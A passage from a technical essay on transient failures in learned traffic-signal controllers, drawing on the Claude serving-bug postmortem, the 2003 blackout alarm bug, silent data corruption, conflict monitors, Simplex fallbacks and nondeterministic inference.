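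A half-finished update could also disrupt coordination between neighbouring junctions. VivaCity's trial on the border of Manchester and Salford used a single policy for five junctions. If three of the five had a new version that timed the lights differently, each junction could run its own version correctly while groups of cars repeatedly arrived at red lights. Nobody has reported this happening there.

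### Three overlapping bugs in an AI service

Cloudflare's engineers found their fault within hours, but the case described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) took weeks to diagnose. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, received poor answers. The company attributes this entirely to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

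On 5 August, one bug began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. At that rate, someone who sent 100 independent test requests would have had a 45 percent chance of having none go to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

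Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. Some people therefore got many affected answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Another bug came from a faulty configuration change made on 25 August to servers that use Google's AI chips (TPUs). It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might contain a few Thai characters. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

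The remaining bug was the hardest to diagnose. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software picks one of the most probable. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared before this step, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. It had converted some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers and left others alone, so different parts of the software ranked different tokens as the most probable.

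In late August 2025 (the post gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers released code that fixed this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. This bug sometimes caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results.

The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together). If batch size varied with how busy the service was, other people's requests could have determined whether a given prompt worked. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before and after the faulty step, and whether debugging tools were on. According to Anthropic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

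The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, so the company didn't open an investigation until late August, when the complaints kept coming. Its evaluations, which are standard sets of test tasks, didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug.

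A short piece of code eventually isolated the compiler bug by giving wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. The company confirmed the bug in a small model called Haiku 3.5, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Like Cloudflare's account, this one comes from the company responsible rather than an independent investigator, though both companies admit to many mistakes.

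Which of these failures can happen at a junction depends on where the policy runs. Misrouting and batch effects are possible in a design like that of Li and colleagues, where a remote server chooses the phase, if the same servers handle many junctions. A policy on its own roadside computer avoids both, because its requests are not batched with other users' requests or routed among a pool of servers.

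The precision problem could arise in either design. Bf16, the 16-bit format involved in Anthropic's case, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If two phases score 16.02 and 16.04, both scores round to 16.0 and tie, whereas 32-bit arithmetic keeps them distinct. A policy trained with 32-bit numbers and installed on a chip that uses 16-bit ones could therefore sometimes choose a different phase from identical readings. This would affect only near ties, so the engineer who installed the policy might never notice the change.

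### A bug with a window of milliseconds

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. *August 14th Blackout* (April 2004), the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found several causes, including trees that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into its power lines. The utility's operators didn't react in time, partly because their alarm software had stopped working.

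The alarms were part of XA/21, a control-room system made by General Electric (GE). The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of XA/21 kept collecting mostly correct readings, and neighbouring organisations continued to receive them. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program, so its operators assumed that nothing was happening.

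Two apparent recoveries made the problem harder to see. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. At 15:08 the computer staff finished restarting the original server. Their checks showed that every expected process was running, but the alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether they worked. The computer staff learned of the problem only at 15:42, after trees had knocked out three major FirstEnergy lines.

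At first, people suspected Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading three days earlier. XA/21 didn't run on Windows, so Blaster couldn't have infected it, but GE didn't immediately rule out some other connection. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how about half a dozen GE employees, working with the utility and outside consultants, went through roughly a million lines of alarm code. They finally reproduced the crash in a laboratory in Florida by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

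The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the exact timing of two processes. A coding error allowed two XA/21 processes to write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. According to GE, XA/21 systems had run for more than three million hours in total without triggering the bug. The added delays presumably helped by giving the two processes more time to collide.

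Accounts differ on how the program failed and when the bug was found. GE attributes the failure to a race condition, while the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, citing FirstEnergy's analysis, says the program "stalled". The Register dates the discovery to about eight weeks after the blackout. *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, an Associated Press story published by CRN, dates it to late October, closer to ten weeks after, and dates the completed fix to 19 November.

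The same story quotes a consultant who blamed the number of unusual events happening at once, and adds that three FirstEnergy lines had already short-circuited by then. But according to the official timeline, the alarms stopped at 14:14 and the first of those lines failed at 15:05, so something else must have triggered the bug.

Only a complete restart of the system could end the alarm failure, so it was not transient. If XA/21 had completely restarted itself after a minute, the same bug would have caused a transient failure and would probably have taken even longer to find.

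A learned traffic signal controller could have a race condition between the process that records vehicle counts and the one that passes them to the policy. Suppose the recording process resets the counts to zero once a second and takes a millisecond to fill in the new ones. If the policy reads the counts at a random moment every second, it will get zeros about once every 17 minutes, or about once every three hours if it reads them every ten seconds. The detectors are working correctly, and a log that stores only the finished counts will show nothing unusual.

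Another failure that afternoon shows how a wrong input can make a sound program useless. MISO, which coordinated the regional grid, used a state estimator, a program that works out the grid's condition from live readings and a model of the network. At about 12:15 it failed to produce an acceptable result because the model listed a line as in service when it wasn't. An analyst corrected the error by 13:00, but he had switched off the automatic runs every five minutes while he worked on the problem and forgot to switch them back on.

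Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the automatic runs, but the estimator failed again because another line had gone out at 14:02. An engineer soon identified the line, but the grid operators mistakenly told him it was in service. A phone call to a neighbouring coordinator at about 15:29 confirmed that the line was out. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

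The state estimator at least showed that something was wrong, because it checked its readings against its model. A policy like Manchester's has no comparable check.

### Processors that compute wrongly

A processor can give a wrong answer even when the software and inputs are correct. When this happens without a crash or an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that the hardware fault behind it can be transient, intermittent or permanent. Google noticed the problem in 2016 or 2017, and engineers at Google and Meta described it in papers in 2021.

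Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts data because of a defect that factory tests missed. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 chips per million. The researchers regard these as minimum figures because their tests don't find every bad chip.

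A defective chip still computes nearly everything correctly. On processors that Google already knew were defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks of continuous testing. Mitra and colleagues describe these errors as frequent, and they are far more frequent than errors caused by radiation, but an afternoon of testing a typical suspect chip will probably find nothing. The same program on the same defective chip may also work one day and fail the next, because voltage, temperature and the chip's internal state vary.

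Even the manufacturers often can't find the fault. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. In 36 percent of these cases, the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the problem. Some of those chips may have been healthy, because Google sometimes returns a whole group when it's hard to tell which chip is at fault. Manufacturers also usually can't run Google's full workloads, so they repeat versions of the factory tests that the chip has already passed.

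*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from clusters where the Chinese technology company ByteDance trains language models. In one incident, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of the model's error, suddenly jumped in the first two runs. The next two were normal. The jumps returned in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different points.

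Engineers at ByteDance usually suspect software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. In one training run, the problem occurred at irregular times, which suggested a hardware fault because a software bug would normally recur at the same point. The engineers stopped the run, took the suspect machines out of service and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

The errors came and went partly because they depended on the numbers being processed. One GPU went wrong only when the values fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. The usual warning signs (temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts) looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. Detailed monitoring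 made errors less frequent on two of them. The reliable method was to run exactly the same work on a suspect GPU and a healthy one and compare the results bit by bit.

The two groups disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which cause errors only after the chip has been in use for a while, and don't expect normal ageing to be responsible. Zheng and colleagues blame wear from heavy use. They found only a quarter of their cases in tests before deployment, and 40 percent appeared after about a year. On either explanation, a processor that works correctly when a city installs it can start making errors later.

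*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's move to a second supplier of GPUs, reports that silent data corruption was still one of the causes of training failures that the company had to deal with on the new machines.

The effect on a traffic signal would depend on which bit of a stored number changed. In the invented example of the one-second dropout, north-south led east-west by 16.0 to 15.0. A computer typically stores 16.0 as 32 bits, each a one or a zero. Changing the last bit gives 16.000002, which leaves the decision the same, but changing one of the bits that set the number's overall size can give 8.0, and east-west then gets the green light.

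Real hardware errors often change more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a very large set of simulated GPU faults in which only a minority of the bit errors involved a single bit. Some faults replaced the result with zero, which would affect a vehicle count the same way as a detector dropout.

Bangkok's administration oversees 578 traffic signals. If a city with that many had one processor at each, and Google's estimate applied to roadside computers, it would have about a 44 percent chance of owning at least one bad chip. That is a rough guide at best, because roadside processors differ from those in data centres and work in different conditions. A bad chip that made one error every seven weeks would have little effect on traffic, since most errors would change nothing and the rest would usually spoil a single decision. But anyone who investigated a spoiled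 decision would find a correct policy, working detectors and a processor that passed its tests.

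## What safety equipment catches and what it lets through

A wrong result from any of these causes has to pass through other equipment before it changes a light. Some designs include an action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. The signal controller then applies its own timing rules. Finally, the conflict monitor checks the lamp circuits.

This equipment is good at stopping dangerous combinations of lights. It does very little to stop actions that are allowed but wrong, and parts of it can remove evidence that an investigator would want.

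### Masks and timing rules

A mask changes the policy's scores. Suppose a junction has four phases, which the policy scores at 16, 15, 21 and 9. The first phase is running, and the signal plan doesn't allow the third to follow it directly. The mask replaces the 21 with a very large negative number, so the first phase now has the highest score and stays green.

The signal controller checks each request from the policy against its own limits. If the policy requests a change after two seconds of green, the signal doesn't change. In most designs the policy can't request green for two crossing directions at once, because it chooses from a list of phases that engineers have already checked.

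Both layers depend on good rules, and the mask also needs up-to-date information about which phase is running. If that information arrives late, the mask may allow a change that the plan no longer permits. The controller has the current state, so it can still block the change.

### How a conflict monitor works

The conflict monitor is a separate device because the controller may be at fault. According to Eberle Design's *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor Operations Manual* (2016), the monitor guards against malfunctions of the controller and the load switches (which turn the lamp circuits on and off) and against mistakes in the cabinet's wiring. A load switch could stick and leave a green lamp lit even while the policy is working correctly.

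Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) describes one monitor's conflict test. A technician solders wire jumpers onto a small card to mark which signals may be green together. The monitor has 16 channels, which make 120 possible pairs, and any pair without a jumper counts as conflicting. If the technician forgets a jumper, the junction will flash unnecessarily and people will soon notice, but an extra jumper permits a dangerous pair, and the mistake may go unnoticed until both signals turn green together.

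The monitor measures the voltage on each lamp circuit. A green, yellow or walk signal counts as on above 25 volts and off below 15, and between those voltages it may count as either. When two conflicting signals are on together, a timer starts, and the monitor trips if the timer reaches 300 milliseconds. If the conflict ends sooner, the timer pauses, and it returns to zero only after 666 milliseconds without a conflict.

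So three conflicts of 100 milliseconds each, with gaps of 400 milliseconds, will trip the monitor, but conflicts of 250 milliseconds with gaps of 750 can repeat indefinitely without tripping this test. A flickering green would probably fail a different test, because the monitor also requires a yellow of at least 2.7 seconds after every green. A flickering walk signal could be harder to catch, since technicians usually switch off the yellow test for pedestrian signals. Eberle Design's monitor also has a function called recurrent pulse detection, which, judging by its name, is meant for this kind of fault.

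The 300 milliseconds fall between two limits in TS 2, a standard from NEMA, the US trade association for electrical manufacturers. As usually quoted, the standard says a monitor must ignore a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds and must trip by 450 milliseconds. Some tolerance is necessary because a momentary overlap or stray voltage would otherwise shut down a healthy junction. The tolerance reduces safety only slightly, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about six metres in 450 milliseconds, and a driver waiting at the stop line would hardly have time to react to the green.

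When the monitor trips, a relay switches the lamps to flashing, and a second set of contacts usually stops the controller's timing. The relay needs power to stay in its normal position, so a dead monitor also makes the junction flash. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. After a conflict, Reno A&E's monitor keeps the junction flashing until someone resets it, usually by pressing a button in the cabinet. Turning the power off and on doesn't clear the fault.

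The monitor stores the fault in two logs. One lists past faults with the cabinet temperature at the time, and the other covers the sequence of the signals. A third log later records the reset. These logs can help show what the lamps did, but the conflict test doesn't use the scores or detector readings behind the policy's choice.

In Denver, a working monitor of this kind should have ended an all-green display within half a second, left the signal flashing until a technician came, and kept a record. The city's spokesperson mentioned only a possible voltage issue. Perhaps the witnesses misread what they saw, or the display was too brief to trip the monitor, although people would struggle to notice one that short. The remaining possibility is a faulty or badly configured monitor.

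A faulty monitor can also be hard to find. Both manufacturers recommend a test at least once a year, but the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) warns that its field test can pass a monitor that has faulty voltage thresholds or behaves irregularly at normal or extreme temperatures. The field test checks only whether the monitor responds correctly to the signal patterns the technician displays.

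### Flashing that ends by itself

For other faults, the safety equipment makes the junction flash only briefly, which a driver sees as a transient failure. If the cabinet's 24-volt supply falls below 18 volts for more than 175 milliseconds, Reno A&E's monitor switches the signals to flashing. They return to normal once the voltage has recovered and a minimum flashing time of 6 to 16 seconds has passed, unless a technician has fitted a jumper that makes this fault permanent.

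The controller normally sends the monitor a message every 100 milliseconds. If none arrives for 300 milliseconds, the monitor also switches the signals to flashing. Normal operation resumes after ten good messages in a row, but the third such failure since midnight lasts until someone resets the monitor. A loose cable that interrupted the messages twice a day could therefore make the junction flash for several seconds each time, for months, without anyone having to visit.

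Whether such an event reaches the fault log can depend on a setting. The controller can signal through a dedicated wire that its own voltage is wrong, but the monitor logs this only if someone has turned the setting on. It can make sense to leave the setting off, because some controllers use the same wire to start scheduled flashing, which would fill the log with routine entries.

### Shielding and Simplex

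*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a more general version of these safeguards, called a shield. A shield works like a mask but also considers what could happen after each action. Engineers write the safety requirement in formal logic and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. Software then finds the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the surroundings do, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

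One example is a water tank that must never run dry. Its valve has to stay in position for at least three seconds after each change, much like a traffic light's minimum green time, and the tank can lose up to one litre a second. If the valve closes with two litres left, the tank may run dry before the valve can open again. A shield therefore forbids closing it at that point, although a rule based only on the present water level would allow it.

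The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the surroundings can do and the shield has the true state of the system. If the tank can lose two litres a second but the model assumes a lower maximum, the shield will sometimes permit a fatal action.

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), uses two controllers. A complicated one normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers have verified is the backup. A decision module hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. The system is safe only if the simple controller and the decision module are both correct and the handover happens early enough.

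The signal controller already keeps the lights lawful, so Simplex would be more useful at a junction for limiting queues. Suppose a side road has room for 30 cars before the queue blocks the previous junction. If up to eight more cars can join before a fixed timing plan starts to shorten the queue, Simplex must switch to that plan by the time 22 are waiting. No switching point is safe if cars arrive faster than the fixed plan can clear them.

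Phan and colleagues tested a version of Simplex with neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020). Their examples included a simulated artificial pancreas and a simulated rover that drives between obstacles. Their design can return control to the network after a handover, and it uses the network's unsafe proposals to retrain the network.

The closest recent test for traffic signals is probably Li and colleagues' nine-hour run with a commercial signal controller. The software never recommended anything outside the signal plan, so the run barely tested the controller's safety limits. To test them, someone would have to send forbidden requests on purpose.

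Shields and Simplex are both vulnerable to detector failures because they will usually get the state of the road from the same detectors as the policy. If a failed detector reports an empty lane, that reading won't trigger the decision module to hand over control. The conflict monitor avoids this problem because it measures the lamp voltages itself, but nothing in an ordinary cabinet measures a waiting queue independently of the detectors.

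### Six failures compared

The table shows how the usual equipment responds to six failures. The times are for Reno A&E's monitor, and the last column refers to that monitor's fault log.

| Failure | Mask and timing rules | Conflict monitor | Fault record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Block the request | Trips at 300 milliseconds | Yes |
| Short yellow | Controller sets the length | Trips if under 2.7 seconds | Yes |
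| Skipped queue | Allow it, unless a rule limits the wait | No response | No |
| Needless switching | Allow it after the minimum green | No response | No |
| Missed pedestrian call | Allow it | No response | No |
| Frozen input | Allow it | No response | No |

Even the protection against short yellows is partial. If a fast road needs four seconds of yellow and a settings error gives it three, the monitor will accept the shorter yellow.

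Needless switching wastes a lot of time. If 5 seconds of yellow and all-red follow each green, a junction with 10-second greens spends a third of its time changing over, compared with a seventh for 30-second greens. A policy that flips between two options with nearly equal scores could shorten the greens from 30 seconds to 10 while keeping every green, yellow and red at a legal length.

A missed pedestrian call leaves even less evidence. If the button press never reaches the controller, or the policy keeps choosing other phases, the pedestrian signal shows a steady "don't walk", which the monitor accepts as a proper display.

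Several safety tests can miss frozen input, where the controller keeps rereading the same old vehicle counts. Reno A&E's monitor trips if the controller's commands and the lamps disagree for a full second, but they still agree when the input is frozen. The monitor also checks that the controller is sending messages, which it continues to do. An optional test requires a watchdog signal to change at least once every 1.5 seconds. This would catch a program that had stopped, but may not catch one that is still running on old counts.

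NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2016), an edition of the TS 2 standard, lists the monitor's functions, and none of them concerns how long anyone has waited. NEMA published a newer edition in 2021.

Engineers could add rules against some of these failures. A two-minute limit on any wait would let the controller prevent the worst skipped queues, but it wouldn't catch a queue that waits 50 seconds when it should have waited 20. The limit also wouldn't help when the detector misses a queue, because the controller then can't measure the wait. The controller can instead give the side road a green light in every cycle, whether or not a detector reports anyone. This works even when a detector has failed, but it gives green time to empty roads.

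People at the junction are more likely to report these failures than the equipment is. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists calls from the public among the most common reasons for reviewing a junction. It notes that drivers get annoyed when they wait at red while nobody uses the green, though some complaints are unjustified because drivers don't know about other constraints, such as the time pedestrians need to cross.

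The manual advises engineers to visit at the time of day and on the type of day when the problem occurred. That is good advice for a badly set timing plan, because the problem will recur under the same conditions. But if a policy made one poor choice because of a one-second dropout, the visit will probably find nothing.

### How a fallback can destroy evidence

In the earlier example of a mask, the third phase had the highest score, 21. Suppose it scored so high only because a detector had reported 12 vehicles that weren't there. The mask removed that choice and the first phase stayed green, as it might have on a normal day, so a log of the final requests would contain nothing odd. The same false reading could later give the highest score to a phase that the mask allows, and nobody would have had any warning. If the controller had instead received the request and rejected it, it could at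 least have recorded the request.

A restart after a power interruption erases anything the controller held only in working memory. If the policy runs on a computer with the same power supply, that could include recent detector readings, waiting times and requests that had not yet taken effect. Reno A&E's monitor ignores interruptions of up to 450 milliseconds. If the power is off for 500 milliseconds or more, the monitor switches the signals to flashing, and after the power returns it normally keeps the controller off for about two more seconds to force a clean start.

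The restart may also remove the error, such as a corrupted vehicle count. The junction then works again, but the investigator has no copy of the state in which it failed. A Simplex handover loses less evidence, but if the learned controller stops running then, nobody can tell whether it would have corrected itself a few seconds later.

When a junction shows green to crossing traffic, it should switch to flashing signals at once, even if its computer has not yet saved its memory, because a crash can happen within seconds. The switch need not destroy any evidence about the lamps, because the conflict monitor is a separate device with its own logs. A learned controller's inputs and scores could be protected in a similar way if it sent them to a separate recorder before each action.

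For less dangerous faults, the case for an immediate fallback is weaker because the fallback also has drawbacks. Flashing red makes every driver stop, and a fixed timing plan doesn't adjust to traffic. In Al Rafi and colleagues' simulation of a Tempe junction, for example, a rule that switched to fixed timing as soon as one detector failed would have made journeys longer in the milder cases.

Cloudflare, an internet company, faced a similar choice after the November outage and a second one on 5 December, which affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both began when a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software in stages and reversed it automatically if something went wrong. After the outages it drew up a plan called "Fail Small", set out in *Code Orange* (2025), to do the same for configuration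 changes by the end of March 2026.

Under the plan, software should also behave more safely when a bad file gets through. In November, the software that read the oversized file should have switched to validated default settings instead of crashing. At worst, bot detection would have lost its latest fine-tuning. If the bot module had failed anyway, the routing software should have let visitors through with a passable classification.

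Falling back to default settings is better for Cloudflare's customers than error pages, but it could make a fault harder to notice. The November file alternated between good and bad versions, so with silent defaults, bot scoring would have switched between current and slightly outdated settings, and few people outside the company would have noticed. The staged releases partly address this because they can alert staff when a rollback begins. The system would also need to send an alert when it uses the defaults and save a copy of the rejected file.

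A city could use the same approach for the settings it sends to its signals. If a new list of detectors failed a check, each junction could keep using the last list that passed, and drivers would not notice. The engineers would still need the rejected list to find out that it included one lane twice.

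## Why the failure often cannot be reproduced

After a junction fails briefly and recovers, an engineer looking for the cause will usually try to reproduce the failure. Doing so would show which conditions matter and give the engineer a way to check a repair.

A failure can be hard to reproduce for four reasons. It may be too rare to wait for. It may have depended on something that nobody recorded. The software may give different outputs for what look like identical inputs. In a simulated rerun, a small difference in one decision changes the traffic that every later decision responds to.

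### Waiting for a rare failure

Suppose a signal fails in one cycle out of 10,000 on average, where a cycle is one full round of the phases and lasts 90 seconds. If every cycle carries the same risk, the chance of getting through n cycles without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. An engineer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure again has to watch until that number falls to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956 cycles

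That means watching day and night for 31 days. A technician who stays for an hour sees 40 cycles and has a 0.4 percent chance of seeing the failure.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude after a repair. If n cycles pass without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 31 days without a failure, the upper limit is one failure in 10,000 cycles, the same as the rate before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, there was a 1 in 20 chance of getting through those 31 days without a failure. To show that the rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was, the signal has to run for 312 days without failing.

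If 100 junctions share the fault, together they get through 29,956 cycles in about seven and a half hours. This helps when the fault is a weakness in a policy they all run, but not when it is a bad cable in one cabinet. If the engineer knows that the failures all happen in the evening peak hour, about 31 hours of watching is enough, one hour each evening for a month. A simulator can repeat that hour without waiting for the next evening, but this works only if the simulator contains the fault, and nobody knows whether it does at the start of an investigation.

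*Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (Strandberg, Ostrand and colleagues, 2020) analyses 532,069 results from 270 consecutive nights of automated tests at Westermo, a company that makes network equipment for railways and power distribution. Of these results, 98.9 percent were passes. A test counted as intermittent if its result kept switching from one night to the next. Between 1 and 3 percent of the tests qualified, depending on how much switching was required. Some of the switching occurred because Westermo kept changing both the software and the tests during those nine months.

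The researchers found an explanation for every test that failed consistently. Among the intermittent ones, 35 causes were still under investigation, and they could find no obvious fix for eight more tests. Intermittent failures also took more work to investigate, requiring an average of 2.0 sources of evidence, such as log files or the history of the code, compared with 1.2 for consistent failures.

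Every test in this comparison had ended the nine months with at least 6 or 13 passes in a row. Some failed later, which was how the researchers recognised that a case remained open. Thirteen passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about one in five.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

An attempt to repeat a failure can miss the condition that caused it. At Westermo, one test checked whether a device's internal temperature sensor gave a plausible value, between 21 and 60 °C. It hardly ever failed for several years, until the company moved its test lab to a place with better air conditioning and one set of equipment ended up very close to an air conditioner. The test then failed if the equipment had been off long enough to cool down and the test ran early in the night, before the hardware had warmed up. If someone had repeated the test an hour later, it would probably have passed.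 The engineers solved the problem by accepting temperatures from 15 to 50 °C.

The other fault was a resource leak. Each time a certain feature ran, the software took a little of a limited resource and never released it, so a test failed only after enough earlier tests had drained the supply. To recheck recent failures quickly, Westermo's scheduling software put those tests near the start of the next night's run. By then the supply was full again, so the test usually passed even though the fault was still there.

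A learned signal controller depends on a lot of state that an investigator could miss. The Manchester policy bases each decision on the last 12 seconds of detector readings, so entering only the queues at the moment of failure would give it a different input. If decisions take effect after a delay, several earlier ones may still be pending at that moment. The policy may also share a computer with camera software that has slowly filled the memory over 40 days, and a technician who restarts the computer before testing it clears that memory.

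A simulator can leave out the same conditions. In *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems*, Strandberg (2021) accepts simulators for some tests but argues that engineers should also test on physical hardware, where they can check timing as well as function. Ideally, they would also test a roadside cabinet in the heat of a summer afternoon.

### Identical inputs and different outputs

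Even an engineer who has recorded everything may rerun the software and get a different result. One reason is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

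Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, but the program produced 102 slightly different answers. A neural network computes its scores through long chains of such sums.

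This matters only if the order changes between runs. Some GPU operations do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that these operations, though often blamed for the changes, are mostly not the cause in language models, because the software that runs the models avoids them. When the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last digit.

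The company found that the order of the additions depends on the batch size. When a batch contains many requests, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. When it contains few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Since the batch size depends on how busy the service is, a user who sends the same request twice can get different answers.

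Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to the large language model Qwen3. The model was set to choose the most probable next token every time, which in theory should make every answer identical. It still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. With new software that kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation in this test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts the explanation and builds on the new software. However, the new software is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

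Much of this doesn't apply to a small policy on a roadside computer. Its batch size never changes, so the same readings should usually give exactly the same scores on the same machine. The scores may differ when an engineer replays the readings at the office. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU or software version may give a different result. An engineer with 10,000 recorded readings might also process them in large batches to save time, which could change the rounding.

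The differences would be tiny, so they could affect only near ties. As a rough illustration, suppose the gap between the two best scores is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and rounding can shift it by 0.00001. One decision in a million could then flip. A policy that decides every 0.6 seconds, like Manchester's, makes 144,000 decisions a day and would reach such a near tie about once a week. For a small policy that uses 32-bit numbers, rounding is therefore a possible cause but rarely the most likely one. It is a much more likely cause if the chip uses 16-bit numbers, or if a language model chooses the phases, as in the Chinese system Traffic-R1.

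Nondeterminism also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. For *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) read 100 closed reports from the open-source projects TensorFlow, scikit-learn, MLflow and AutoGPT. In one TensorFlow case, developers struggled to decide whether a change had improved a model's accuracy because repeated attempts to reproduce the problem gave inconsistent results. In other cases, developers ran the software many times with different random starting values or compared the results statistically.

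Developers worked on reproducing the problem in 42 percent of the reports, but Adnan and colleagues did not count how often they succeeded. The sample also includes requests for new features, where there is no failure to reproduce. More relevantly, reproducing the issue was a notable difficulty in four of the 100 reports, and checking a fix despite nondeterminism was one in another four. Those numbers are small, but the sample contains only closed reports, so it misses any problem that stayed open because nobody could reproduce it.

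### Failures that disappear under observation

Programmers call a bug a heisenbug if it vanishes or changes when someone tries to study it. Electronics engineers have an older term, the probe effect, for the way a measuring instrument alters the circuit it touches. In software, the usual cause is timing, because writing each extra line to a log slows the program slightly.

The earlier race condition at a junction, where the policy could read zeros in the millisecond after each reset of the vehicle counts, could behave this way. Suppose the policy normally reads the counts just before the reset but occasionally runs late and reads zeros. An engineer who suspects this adds a line that logs each reading first, which takes three milliseconds. The policy now reads the counts after they have been refilled, even when it runs slightly late, so the failures stop. When the engineer removes the logging,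 the failures return.

*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) points out that tools which record a program in great detail often make the bug even less likely to appear. Anthropic's compiler bug also behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on. Changing the timing can also make a bug easier to reproduce, and added delays finally exposed the race condition in the XA/21 alarm software.

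### How a rerun drifts away from the event

Traffic adds another difficulty because each decision affects the next input. An invented junction shows how quickly this can matter. Every 15 seconds, its policy gives green to the road with the longer queue, or leaves the lights alone if the queues are equal. Three vehicles arrive on each road in that time. Six vehicles leave the road with green if the lights stay the same, but only four leave if they change, because yellow and all-red take up 5 seconds.

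In the real event, north-south has a green light and 10 queued vehicles, while east-west has 11. An engineer later reruns the event in a simulator. The simulator places one east-west car slightly too far back for the detector to count, and the car never joins the queue. The table gives the north-south queue first.

| Seconds | Queues in the event | Decision | Queues in the rerun | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
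| 0 | 10 and 11 | Change to east-west | 10 and 10 | Keep north-south |
| 15 | 13 and 10 | Change to north-south | 7 and 13 | Change to east-west |
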